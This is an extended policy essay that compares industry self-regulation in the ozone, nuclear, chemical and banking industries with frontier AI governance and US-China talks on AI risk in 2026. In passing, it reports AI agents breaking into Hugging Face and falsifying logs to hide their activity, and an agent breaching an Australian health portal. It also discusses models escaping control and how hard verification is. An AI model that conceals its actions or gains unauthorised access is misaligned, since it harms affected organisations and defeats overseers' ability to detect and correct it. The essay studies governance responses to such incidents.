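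Maxwell and Briscoe reply that DuPont had in effect chosen substitutes in 1986 and that the panel only sped up the plan. They add that company officials knew the panel's findings would lead to faster regulation. If so, the science influenced DuPont partly by changing what it expected governments to do.

Ted Parson, a law professor who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, makes the strongest objection to the commercial explanation. In a reply in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), he says that DuPont had no proven substitutes when governments agreed to the 50% cut. At an EPA workshop in mid-1986, the company repeated what it had said in 1979 because it had done no research since. American producers had accepted something like a freeze on emissions, and they "screamed bloody murder" when their government demanded much more. The main technical breakthroughs began in early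 1988, after the treaty.

Parson traces the story of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 journal article whose authors had interviewed executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival. Maxwell co-wrote an article on the British response in the same journal that year, so Parson probably meant that article. But the 1997 study claims only that DuPont had made limited progress and expected to do better than its competitors.

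DuPont's spending on substitutes partly supports both accounts. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) reports that the company spent about $70 million in the late 1970s, revived the programme in 1986, and committed over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. It restarted the work before the treaty but greatly expanded it afterwards. A company can expect an advantage over rivals with smaller laboratories before it has a finished product. Commercial interest explains why DuPont could accept limits, and the new evidence best explains when it did, but Parson's chronology makes it unlikely that DuPont wanted cuts as deep as those it got.

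Even a company that correctly identifies its interest can gain less than it hoped. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that in chemicals "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". But Congress taxed part of the extra profit from the last CFCs and restricted some substitutes because they also damaged ozone. Electronics companies, which had been among DuPont's most profitable CFC customers, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them.

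Falkner adds that producers had power because governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, and so depended on the producers to tell them what was feasible. The original treaty left out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage than CFCs and were central to the industry's plans. DuPont later expanded production of HCFCs, while ICI moved faster to chemicals without chlorine. European governments other than France then pressed for earlier limits on HCFCs than the United States wanted. Legislators who ask which safeguards work depend on AI developers in a similar way, although outside evaluators could reduce that dependence.

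### A grid for predicting governments' positions

Governments, too, disagreed about how strict the ozone treaty should be. In *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994) predicted each country's position from how much the pollution would harm it (its vulnerability) and how much it would have to spend to reduce the pollution (its abatement cost). For ozone, they measured vulnerability by rates of skin cancer, which ultraviolet light can cause, and costs as a share of national income, so that they could compare small and large economies.

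| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Bystander: little reason to act, but little to lose | Pusher: demands strict rules |
| **High cost** | Dragger: resists strict rules | Intermediate: wants protection but finds it expensive |

The grid has a mixed record. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) report in *National Self-interest* that its predictions were largely right for ozone. When they applied it to a European agreement on acid rain, only the pushers behaved as predicted, and most other countries were passive. Ian Rowlands later tested the grid on climate policy and found that 11 of 24 countries acted as it predicted. With three categories of behaviour, random guesses would have been right about eight times.

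Even for ozone, the grid was wrong about two important countries. It classified West Germany as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, but both supported large cuts by the end of the negotiations. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta allow for such changes, since new technology can lower a country's costs and new evidence can change its view of the danger. But the explanation is circular unless researchers estimate the costs and risks before the country changes its position.

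Researchers could sort AI developers in the same way, by how much an accident would harm them and how much precautions would cost them. For ozone, researchers had skin cancer rates, although these also depended on other things. No one has a comparable measure of a company's exposure to an AI catastrophe, so the result would depend heavily on the researcher's own estimate of the risk.

### Nuclear power: inspections with a regulator behind them

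On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody, but it ruined the reactor and led many thousands of people to leave their homes. A presidential commission criticised both the industry and its federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Before the end of the year, the utilities that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect their plants.

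The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO through interviews and industry documents in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, which gave well-run utilities reason to worry about badly run ones hundreds of miles away. Since 1975, federal law had also required every reactor owner to help pay for an accident at any plant if the damage exceeded that plant owner's insurance.

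INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect how a plant operates. It grades the plants and shares the results with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, which can embarrass those whose plants do badly. The industry's mutual insurer also required utilities to belong to INPO. Trout's proposed mutual insurer for AI developers would work similarly.

Peer pressure had limits, as Rees found at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board to act, and the company's top executives left. Rees concluded that INPO worked partly because the NRC had the power to close plants, which INPO lacked.

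American plants became more reliable in the decade after INPO's creation, with far fewer unplanned shutdowns. But Rees could not compare members with non-members, because every nuclear utility joined. The NRC had tightened its own rules after the accident, and utilities lost money whenever a plant was idle, so these two pressures might account for much of the improvement.

INPO also kept its inspection reports confidential so that utilities would speak frankly. A group linked to Public Citizen sued for copies that INPO had given the NRC, but a federal appeals court ruled against the group in 1992. Outsiders therefore had to trust INPO's judgment of its own members. METR and Apollo Research have negotiated more freedom to publish what they find at Anthropic and OpenAI, but they inspect these companies by invitation.

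The utilities had another advantage that AI developers lack. In 1979 most of them were local monopolies, and state regulators usually let them recover reasonable costs from customers. A utility could therefore share a safety improvement with another without losing sales, while an AI developer that does the same may help a rival release a better model.

### Chemicals: promises without penalties

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry responded in 1985 with Responsible Care, a set of principles on health, safety and the environment. In the US, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted the programme in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had codes of practice, but in its first decade it required no outside inspections, and the association did not expel companies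 that ignored the codes.

Congress also responded to Bhopal, with a 1986 law that made factories report their releases of toxic chemicals. Researchers later used those reports to check the industry's promises. Andrew King and Michael Lenox did so in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), which covered more than 3,000 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

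Emissions fell among both members and non-members, but King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly. Dirtier companies were also more likely to belong. A company with a poor record could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it had promised, and the association had no effective way to stop it. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

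Responsible Care began after an accident, so emissions may be the wrong measure of it. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that the programme did not reduce pollution between 1988 and 2001, but in a separate study they estimated that membership made accidents about two-thirds less likely. Companies choose whether to join, so both results depend on how well the researchers corrected for differences between members and non-members. The contrast between the results still makes sense, because an explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its workers, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

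For frontier AI, this implies that voluntary rules might do more to prevent accidents that damage the developer than harms that fall on others. The companies' 2023 commitments to the White House could test this, but AI has no equivalent of the factories' emissions reports to show how often models caused harm before and after them.

### Banking: a common standard that rivals found harder to meet

Bank capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to pay. Mexico's announcement in 1982 that it could not repay its debts made clear that large American banks had too little capital to cover heavy losses on foreign loans. In 1983 Congress agreed to give more money to the International Monetary Fund, which was lending to the debtor countries, but also told regulators to make American banks hold more capital. The banks complained that Japanese competitors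 could lend more cheaply because they held less capital.

In January 1987 American and British regulators agreed on a joint capital standard for banks. Banks from other countries risked losing access to New York and London, the two main financial centres, if they did not meet it. Japan and the other leading economies then negotiated the Basel accord of July 1988, which required international banks to have capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992.

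The same rule can affect competitors differently. In a hypothetical case, two banks each have $100 billion in ordinary business loans, but one has $6 billion in capital and the other has $3 billion. To hold capital equal to 8% of those loans, the first must raise $2 billion and the second $5 billion. The first bank may welcome the rule because it costs its rival more.

Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that American politicians sought the Basel Accord to satisfy both voters who resented helping banks and banks that did not want to lose business. An international rule could do this by shifting part of the cost of regulation to foreign banks, and American and British market power made it hard for others to refuse. If governments had simply wanted to fix a danger they all shared, Oatley and Nabors wrote, Japan and others should have wanted a common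 standard too, but they preferred to leave things alone.

Ethan Kapstein had earlier given more weight to central bankers' shared concern about the banking system's stability and their growing agreement on how to measure capital. The accord could have served both purposes, since a rule that burdens a rival may also make that rival less likely to go bankrupt.

John Wagster's 1996 study of investors' reactions to news leading up to the accord complicates Oatley and Nabors's argument. He estimated that shareholders in Japanese banks gained about 32%. Japan had won the right for its banks to count part of the unrealised profit on their shareholdings as capital, which made the standard much easier to meet while the Tokyo stock market was high. The gains suggest that American officials failed to shift costs to Japan, at least at first, though they may still have meant to. Evidence about who gained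 from a rule is therefore a poor guide to why officials wanted it.

### Five conditions, checked against frontier AI

The four industries suggest five conditions that make established companies more willing to accept binding rules, though what each industry accepted differed. CFC producers and banks became subject to new laws. Nuclear utilities, which already had a strong regulator, added private inspections. American chemical companies mainly made voluntary commitments.

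| Condition | Ozone | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Banking | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute or other way to comply | Known but unproven | Better training and procedures | Better management | More capital or less lending | Ready for audits and reports, uncertain for control of stronger models |
| Visible accident or crisis | Ozone hole, 1985 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Bhopal, 1984 | Debt crisis, 1982 | Hugging Face hack, 2026 |
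| Few companies | Fewer than six main producers | Dozens of utilities | Well over 100 members | Many banks, few governments | About five leading developers |
| Credible threat of worse rules | American limits without a treaty | Shutdown by the NRC | New laws, but no penalty within the programme | Loss of access to New York and London | Stricter state and federal laws |
| Measurable compliance | Tonnes of chemicals | Inspections and shutdown records | Emissions, but not compliance with the codes | Capital ratio | Computing power, but safety only in part |

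All four industries accepted some common rule, so comparing them cannot show whether any condition is necessary for acceptance. Climate policy is a useful contrast. Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that it would be harder than ozone because the costs of cutting emissions would fall on concentrated industries while the benefits would be spread widely. With CFCs, the main producers could gain from regulation and many customers shared the cost. Frontier AI is more like climate in this respect because a few developers would pay for safeguards that protect everyone. It differs in that an accident could also hurt those developers badly.

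#### Substitutes

Parson's account of ozone suggests that legislators can act before a substitute is ready, because the threat of a limit can lead companies to develop it. But chemists already knew of a couple of dozen plausible replacements for CFCs in the 1970s. Nobody has a comparable list of proven methods for controlling models far more capable than today's. An audit law can work without those methods, but a law that barred developers from releasing such models until they had them could block releases for a long time.

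AI developers also have no separate product to sell in place of the one that governments restrict. DuPont could stop selling a cheap chemical and sell an expensive one to the same customers. A developer that makes its model safer still sells the same service and may not be able to charge more for it. Auditors and verification organizations may be the companies most like DuPont, because the law would create a market for their services.

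#### A visible accident

The Hugging Face hack did far less harm than Bhopal, but an event can change an industry without killing anyone. Nobody died at Three Mile Island, and scientists discovered the ozone hole through measurements rather than an accident. Both persuaded people that something worse could happen, and the hack had a similar effect on Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

At Three Mile Island, however, the plant's owner lost a reactor worth hundreds of millions of dollars and faced years of cleanup, so other utilities could see what an accident would cost them. OpenAI suffered no comparable loss from the hack that has become public. Its rivals therefore learned more about the danger to the public than about the danger to themselves, which is the one the model of shared exposure depends on.

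#### The number of companies

Frontier AI meets the condition of having a small group of producers at least as well as ozone did, and much better than chemicals. But INPO managed with dozens of members, so a small group is not essential when members can see how the others behave and someone can punish those that do badly. The group of frontier AI companies also does not stay small, because a company can move from a minor position to the frontier within a few years, whereas nearly all the CFC producers had decades of experience with the product. Open-weight models add users who can change a model without belonging to any agreement.

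#### The threat of worse rules

The threat of government action best distinguishes the successful cases from Responsible Care, which at first failed to reduce pollution. DuPont expected American limits, a nuclear utility could lose its right to operate, and a Japanese bank could lose access to two large markets. But a chemical company could ignore its association's codes and remain a member. Four cases are too few to prove that the threat was decisive, but the pattern is consistent with what Rees saw at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, where the same inspectors had much more influence after the regulator acted.

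The threat of regulation facing AI developers has grown since the midterm elections, but it is still uncertain because any federal law needs Republican votes in the Senate. A federal law that blocked stricter state rules would also remove one of developers' main reasons to cooperate, unless it gave a federal official equally strong powers.

The threat of regulation at home can also encourage companies to seek rules that cover their foreign competitors. DuPont wanted European producers under the same limits, and American banks wanted Japanese banks to hold more capital. An American AI developer that expects strict rules at home has the same reason to want foreign rivals to follow them.

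#### Measuring compliance

Ozone negotiators could measure the chemicals they were limiting. Haas cites an American proposal to calculate a country's consumption as its production plus imports, minus exports and any amount destroyed. An official could check this calculation without understanding atmospheric chemistry, although smuggling and false reports could still make it wrong.

AI regulators can measure computing power in a similar way, but two developers could use the same amount and take very different precautions. Both could also publish a framework and report incidents on time, even if only one framework would prevent an accident.

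The Basel accord measured a bank's risk roughly, by sorting its assets into fixed categories. A bank had to hold $8 billion in capital against $100 billion in ordinary business loans, but none against the same amount of bonds from the governments of rich countries. It could therefore meet the standard without raising capital, by buying bonds and lending less to businesses. That made some banks safer, but banks also had an incentive to choose the riskiest loans within each category, since a loan to a struggling company required no more capital than a loan to a strong one.

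A developer could likewise train a model just below 10^26 operations, or put its best staff on the tests that auditors check and neglect the rest. INPO's inspectors dealt with a similar problem by spending weeks watching how people worked, as well as checking numbers. They knew what good practice looked like from decades of reactor operation, and evaluators of frontier models do not yet have comparable experience.

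## Bargaining between governments over shared AI risk

European CFC producers and Japanese banks came under the same rules as their American competitors only because governments reached agreements. For frontier AI, the governments that matter most are those of the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers and see each other as their main rivals. In a consensus statement published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026), experts from both countries described AI as a core source of future competitiveness that also poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone". A government that agrees with both points still has to decide whether to hold back its own developers when the other government might not do the same.

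### Why rivals may not hold back

In an invented game, two states each choose whether to restrain their developers or race. The numbers are one state's payoffs, and its rival's are the same.

| What happens | If a race can be won safely | If racing endangers the winner too |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| It races and its rival restrains | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains and its rival races | 1 | 1 |

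If two rival states each think they can win safely, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 2, although both would get 3 if they both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If each state instead thinks an uncontrolled model would ruin the country that built it, they are in an assurance game, in which each would rather hold back provided its rival does too. With these payoffs, a state holds back if it thinks there is a more than 50% chance that its rival will.

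Verification can help even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states sign a 10-year agreement, and each will resume racing as soon as it catches the other cheating. A state that complies earns 3 a year, or 30 in total. A state that cheats undetected for k years earns 4 a year until it is caught and 2 a year afterward, for a total of 4k + 2(10 − k), or 20 + 2k. It therefore gains by cheating only if it can hide for more than five years. This result is less reassuring for AI than for warships, because one secret training run might give a state a lasting advantage within months.

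The leader and the follower also want different agreements. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead. A freeze on all progress would preserve that gap, so China would have to accept second place. A ceiling slightly above the current American level would let Chinese developers catch up, ending the American lead. Either agreement might make both countries safer, but the two governments would disagree about which to sign, as in the disputes over common standards that Krasner describes.

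Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states may turn down a deal that benefits them if it benefits a rival more, which political scientists call the problem of relative gains. Robert Powell replied in 1991 that states have reason to do this when the rival could use its extra gains to bring military force against them. Frontier AI seems to meet Powell's condition, since a model that finds security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

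### Which states should push for limits

The grid that Sprinz and Vaahtoranta used for ozone predicts a state's position from its vulnerability and the cost of restraint. The ratings for AI below are rough judgments.

| State | Vulnerability | Cost of restraint | Predicted role |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High | Very high | Intermediate |
| China | High | High | Intermediate |
| European Union | High | Fairly low | Pusher |
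| United Kingdom | High | Fairly low | Pusher |
| States without frontier developers | Varies | Low, unless they lose access to models | Pusher or bystander |

The EU fits best, because it has few frontier developers that regulation would hold back and has binding rules for general-purpose AI models. The UK fits only partly. It hosted the first global AI safety summit in 2023, but at the Paris summit in February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign a non-binding declaration that China and the EU signed.

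The United States has behaved more like a dragger than an intermediate. It has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The grid can explain this behavior if American officials think the risk is small, but researchers would need evidence of that belief other than the officials' refusal to act.

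China's public position is closer to a pusher's. At the White House in September 2026, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). But a follower gives up little by appealing for caution in general terms, since the leader would lose most from a slowdown. China is also spreading the technology. At a conference in Shanghai in July, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026).

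Those partnerships show why countries without frontier developers may not push for limits. They have no developers to restrain, but they may want cheap access to capable models more than protection from a risk that seems remote. They are still exposed to harm from foreign AI systems. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. An Australian law could punish that breach but could not make an American company test its agents differently before using them, so Australia has good reason to want an international rule.

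### From a failed meeting to a dialogue

American and Chinese officials first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in California in 2023. A follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024 went badly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that China tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Even so, the two governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

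The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing AI talks with China until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold a dialogue on AI, which China's foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials held a first exchange shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. On the day of the summit, Trump was still playing down new guardrails. He said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

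The two governments then published separate accounts of their agreement. In both, they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says that both sides agreed to use Trump's term. China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout and places the dialogue seventh of eight items. The next exchange is due in November in China's text and "by November" in the American one.

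Neither account includes limits on what developers may build or provisions for inspections. The White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, which would leave out many accidents regulators would want to know about.

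### What happened in November

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American aims for AI talks with China. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". This goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks includes the new agreement. In the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In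 Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for cooperation to ensure that AI "remains under human control", which is much less specific. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained which military actions count as major or how anyone would check compliance.

Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails", but gave no details or date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The leaders' meeting thus produced two spoken commitments, neither of which requires developers to do anything. News reports from Shenzhen do not mention a separate session of the officials' dialogue. The incident channel also seems to have made little progress. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported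 that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism whose scope and operation were still unclear. The leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The United States and China continued to compete throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, and China threatened countermeasures.

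### Why a hotline depends on reporting at home

An incident channel appeals even to governments that want to race. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick, believable explanation could prevent retaliation, which would benefit both countries without slowing either one's developers.

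But a government can only report accidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a system at home that obliges its large AI developers to disclose grave accidents. The two sides would also have to decide how bad an accident must be before one alerts the other, and would probably want engineers to staff the channel.

The United States has only part of such a system. California already requires large developers to report critical incidents to the state, and New York will from January 2027. Neither law requires developers to tell the federal officials who would contact Beijing. The FRONTIER Act would require this, but it is still in committee. China's general cybersecurity rules require network operators to report serious incidents, but they may not cover a model that deceives its developer without disrupting a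 network.

The threshold for reporting is hard to settle. Triolo suggested that the channel might cover any case where an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face hack would probably meet Triolo's test but not Chan's, since it hurt nobody and cost little. A low threshold would give earlier warning, but a rival would learn something from each report about what the reporting country's models can do and where its defences are weak.

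Even a strict reporting duty may leave some incidents unreported, because a developer may not know what its own models have done. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. A government could also pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. The other government would want evidence, such as the agent's instructions, which the developer might regard as a trade secret.

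### Two lessons from nuclear weapons

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have published two papers on arms control that bear on AI. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), they interpret the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two superpowers competed almost everywhere, but both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. A superpower that restrained only its own allies risked weakening its side, but if both restrained their allies, neither lost ground to the other. The treaty recognised five nuclear states and barred its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons.

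A similar agreement on AI would be easier to reach than one on mutual restraint, because the United States and China would both keep their lead over everyone else. Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* that Trump has said no other country is close to the two of them. They could agree to withhold advanced chips and model weights from third countries and call this a safety measure. The agreement would reduce the number of places where an accident could start, but would do nothing about the developers most likely to cause one. A power-based explanation would predict this kind of agreement.

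So far, neither the United States nor China is behaving like a member of such a cartel. China is offering partnerships and open models to other countries, and the United States aims its chip controls mainly at China. The two would also need help from Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines used to produce them.

In their second paper, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals so often engage in expensive arms races that an agreement could have prevented. They argue that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it endangers the state being monitored. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, they cannot reach an agreement, even if both would prefer one. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, great power competition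 between the world wars, and the Cold War. By their estimate, these three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

How much secret information monitors need depends on what an agreement limits. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite without inspecting the other's bases. Counting AI chips in large data centres might also reveal few secrets. But a count can't show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or serving customers. To find out, an inspector might want training records, code or the model itself, any of which could help a rival copy the model or find ways to attack it.

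According to an analysis from Fudan University, a White House memorandum accuses China-based groups of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. A government that already suspects ordinary customers of this would be very reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors.

Engineers may be able to make more agreements possible. A device that measured how much computation a data centre used, and proved the figure was genuine without exposing the data, would give inspectors more assurance for the same loss of secrecy. Nobody has shown that such a system would withstand a determined government's attempts to cheat. Export controls make even counting chips harder, because they encourage China to build its own, which do not appear in American sales records. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could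 still buy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

### What the treaty proposals assume

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training and ban research towards superintelligence. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them.

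The proposal makes sense if both governments believe that superintelligence would endanger its builder too, so it assumes the second column of the invented game. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. The research ban would also be harder to verify than the limit on training, because a few people with ordinary computers can start developing a better algorithm.

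*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a conditional treaty that requires less agreement at the start. Models above a computing threshold would undergo audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk became unacceptable. Governments could sign while still disagreeing about how dangerous AI is, as long as they accepted the institutes' judgment later. That disagreement could return when the network had to decide whether to pause development. If Chinese and American institutes reached opposite conclusions about an American model and the network called for a pause, the United States would have to stop a leading company based on the judgment of a group that included its rival.

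Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues assume the rivalry will continue. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), they ask whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They find research on verification and shared protocols relatively suitable for cooperation. Whether Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods meets these criteria depends on the test. Explaining how to run a test fairly reveals little, but a detailed test for help with biological weapons might contain dangerous knowledge.

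Any treaty would also need terms for withdrawal. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave with three months' notice if they decide that extraordinary events have endangered their supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. For AI, the notice period should depend on how long the remaining states would need to catch up. If a state needed six months to restart a suspended training programme, three months' notice would leave it three months behind. Nine months would give it time to respond, provided inspections continued until the withdrawal took effect. Longer notice would protect the states that stay but might discourage some from joining.

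American politics adds another obstacle. The Senate can approve a treaty only by a two-thirds vote, which means 67 senators if all of them vote. With their 56 seats, Democrats would need at least 11 Republicans. A president could make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president could abandon it. China would know that when deciding how much to give up in return.

### Would shared fear be enough?

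The recent history of the talks is the best available evidence that beliefs matter. Chinese officials dismissed runaway AI in 2024, and the Trump administration at first had little interest in the subject. After Mythos, both governments were willing to talk. Their basic rivalry had not changed, so a simple account of their interests would not have predicted this shift. Public pressure may partly explain why Trump later announced the joint guardrails, since he did so after his party's midterm losses and during a series of technology outages that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. It explains the quiet talks in May less well.

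However, an official who learns that a new model can break into hospitals and banks may fear losing control of such models, or may fear that China will build one. The first fear is a reason for mutual restraint, while the second is a reason to go faster. Bessent expressed the second when he called Chinese models dangerous and said that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Trump expressed both at the same press conference, worrying that super intelligence "may be too super" but also saying that "whoever wins SI wins".

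A change in beliefs would therefore lead to mutual restraint only if both governments concluded that their own most advanced models could escape control, and each believed that the other had concluded this too. If only one government were convinced, restraint would leave it worse off against a rival that still expected to win. Public evidence about accidents would do more to produce this shared belief than secret intelligence, because each government would know that the other had seen it. The incident channel could help build this shared belief even if neither country ever used it in a crisis.

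Such a change would also make relative gains less important, because a lead in a technology that might destroy its owner is worth less. The leader would therefore give up less by accepting a limit. However, both governments would still want powerful AI that they could control, and they would probably disagree about how capable AI had to be before it became dangerous. China could reasonably argue that catching up with existing American models added no new risk, while the United States could argue that it added a second country where something might go wrong.

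Governments would still need verification, but it could be less demanding. In the invented game, a state that thinks it can win safely needs to know that it would catch a cheater and could retaliate in time, whereas a state that fears its own models needs only enough confidence that its rival shares the fear. The more harm a secret programme could do, the more confidence a state needs. If one hidden training run could end in catastrophe, even a 10% chance of cheating might be too high for a state to give up its lead.

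Trump told Fox News after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". On those terms, the two governments can share safety tests, report accidents and keep people in charge of weapons. These measures don't require major concessions or inspections of each other's laboratories, while a limit on training would require both.
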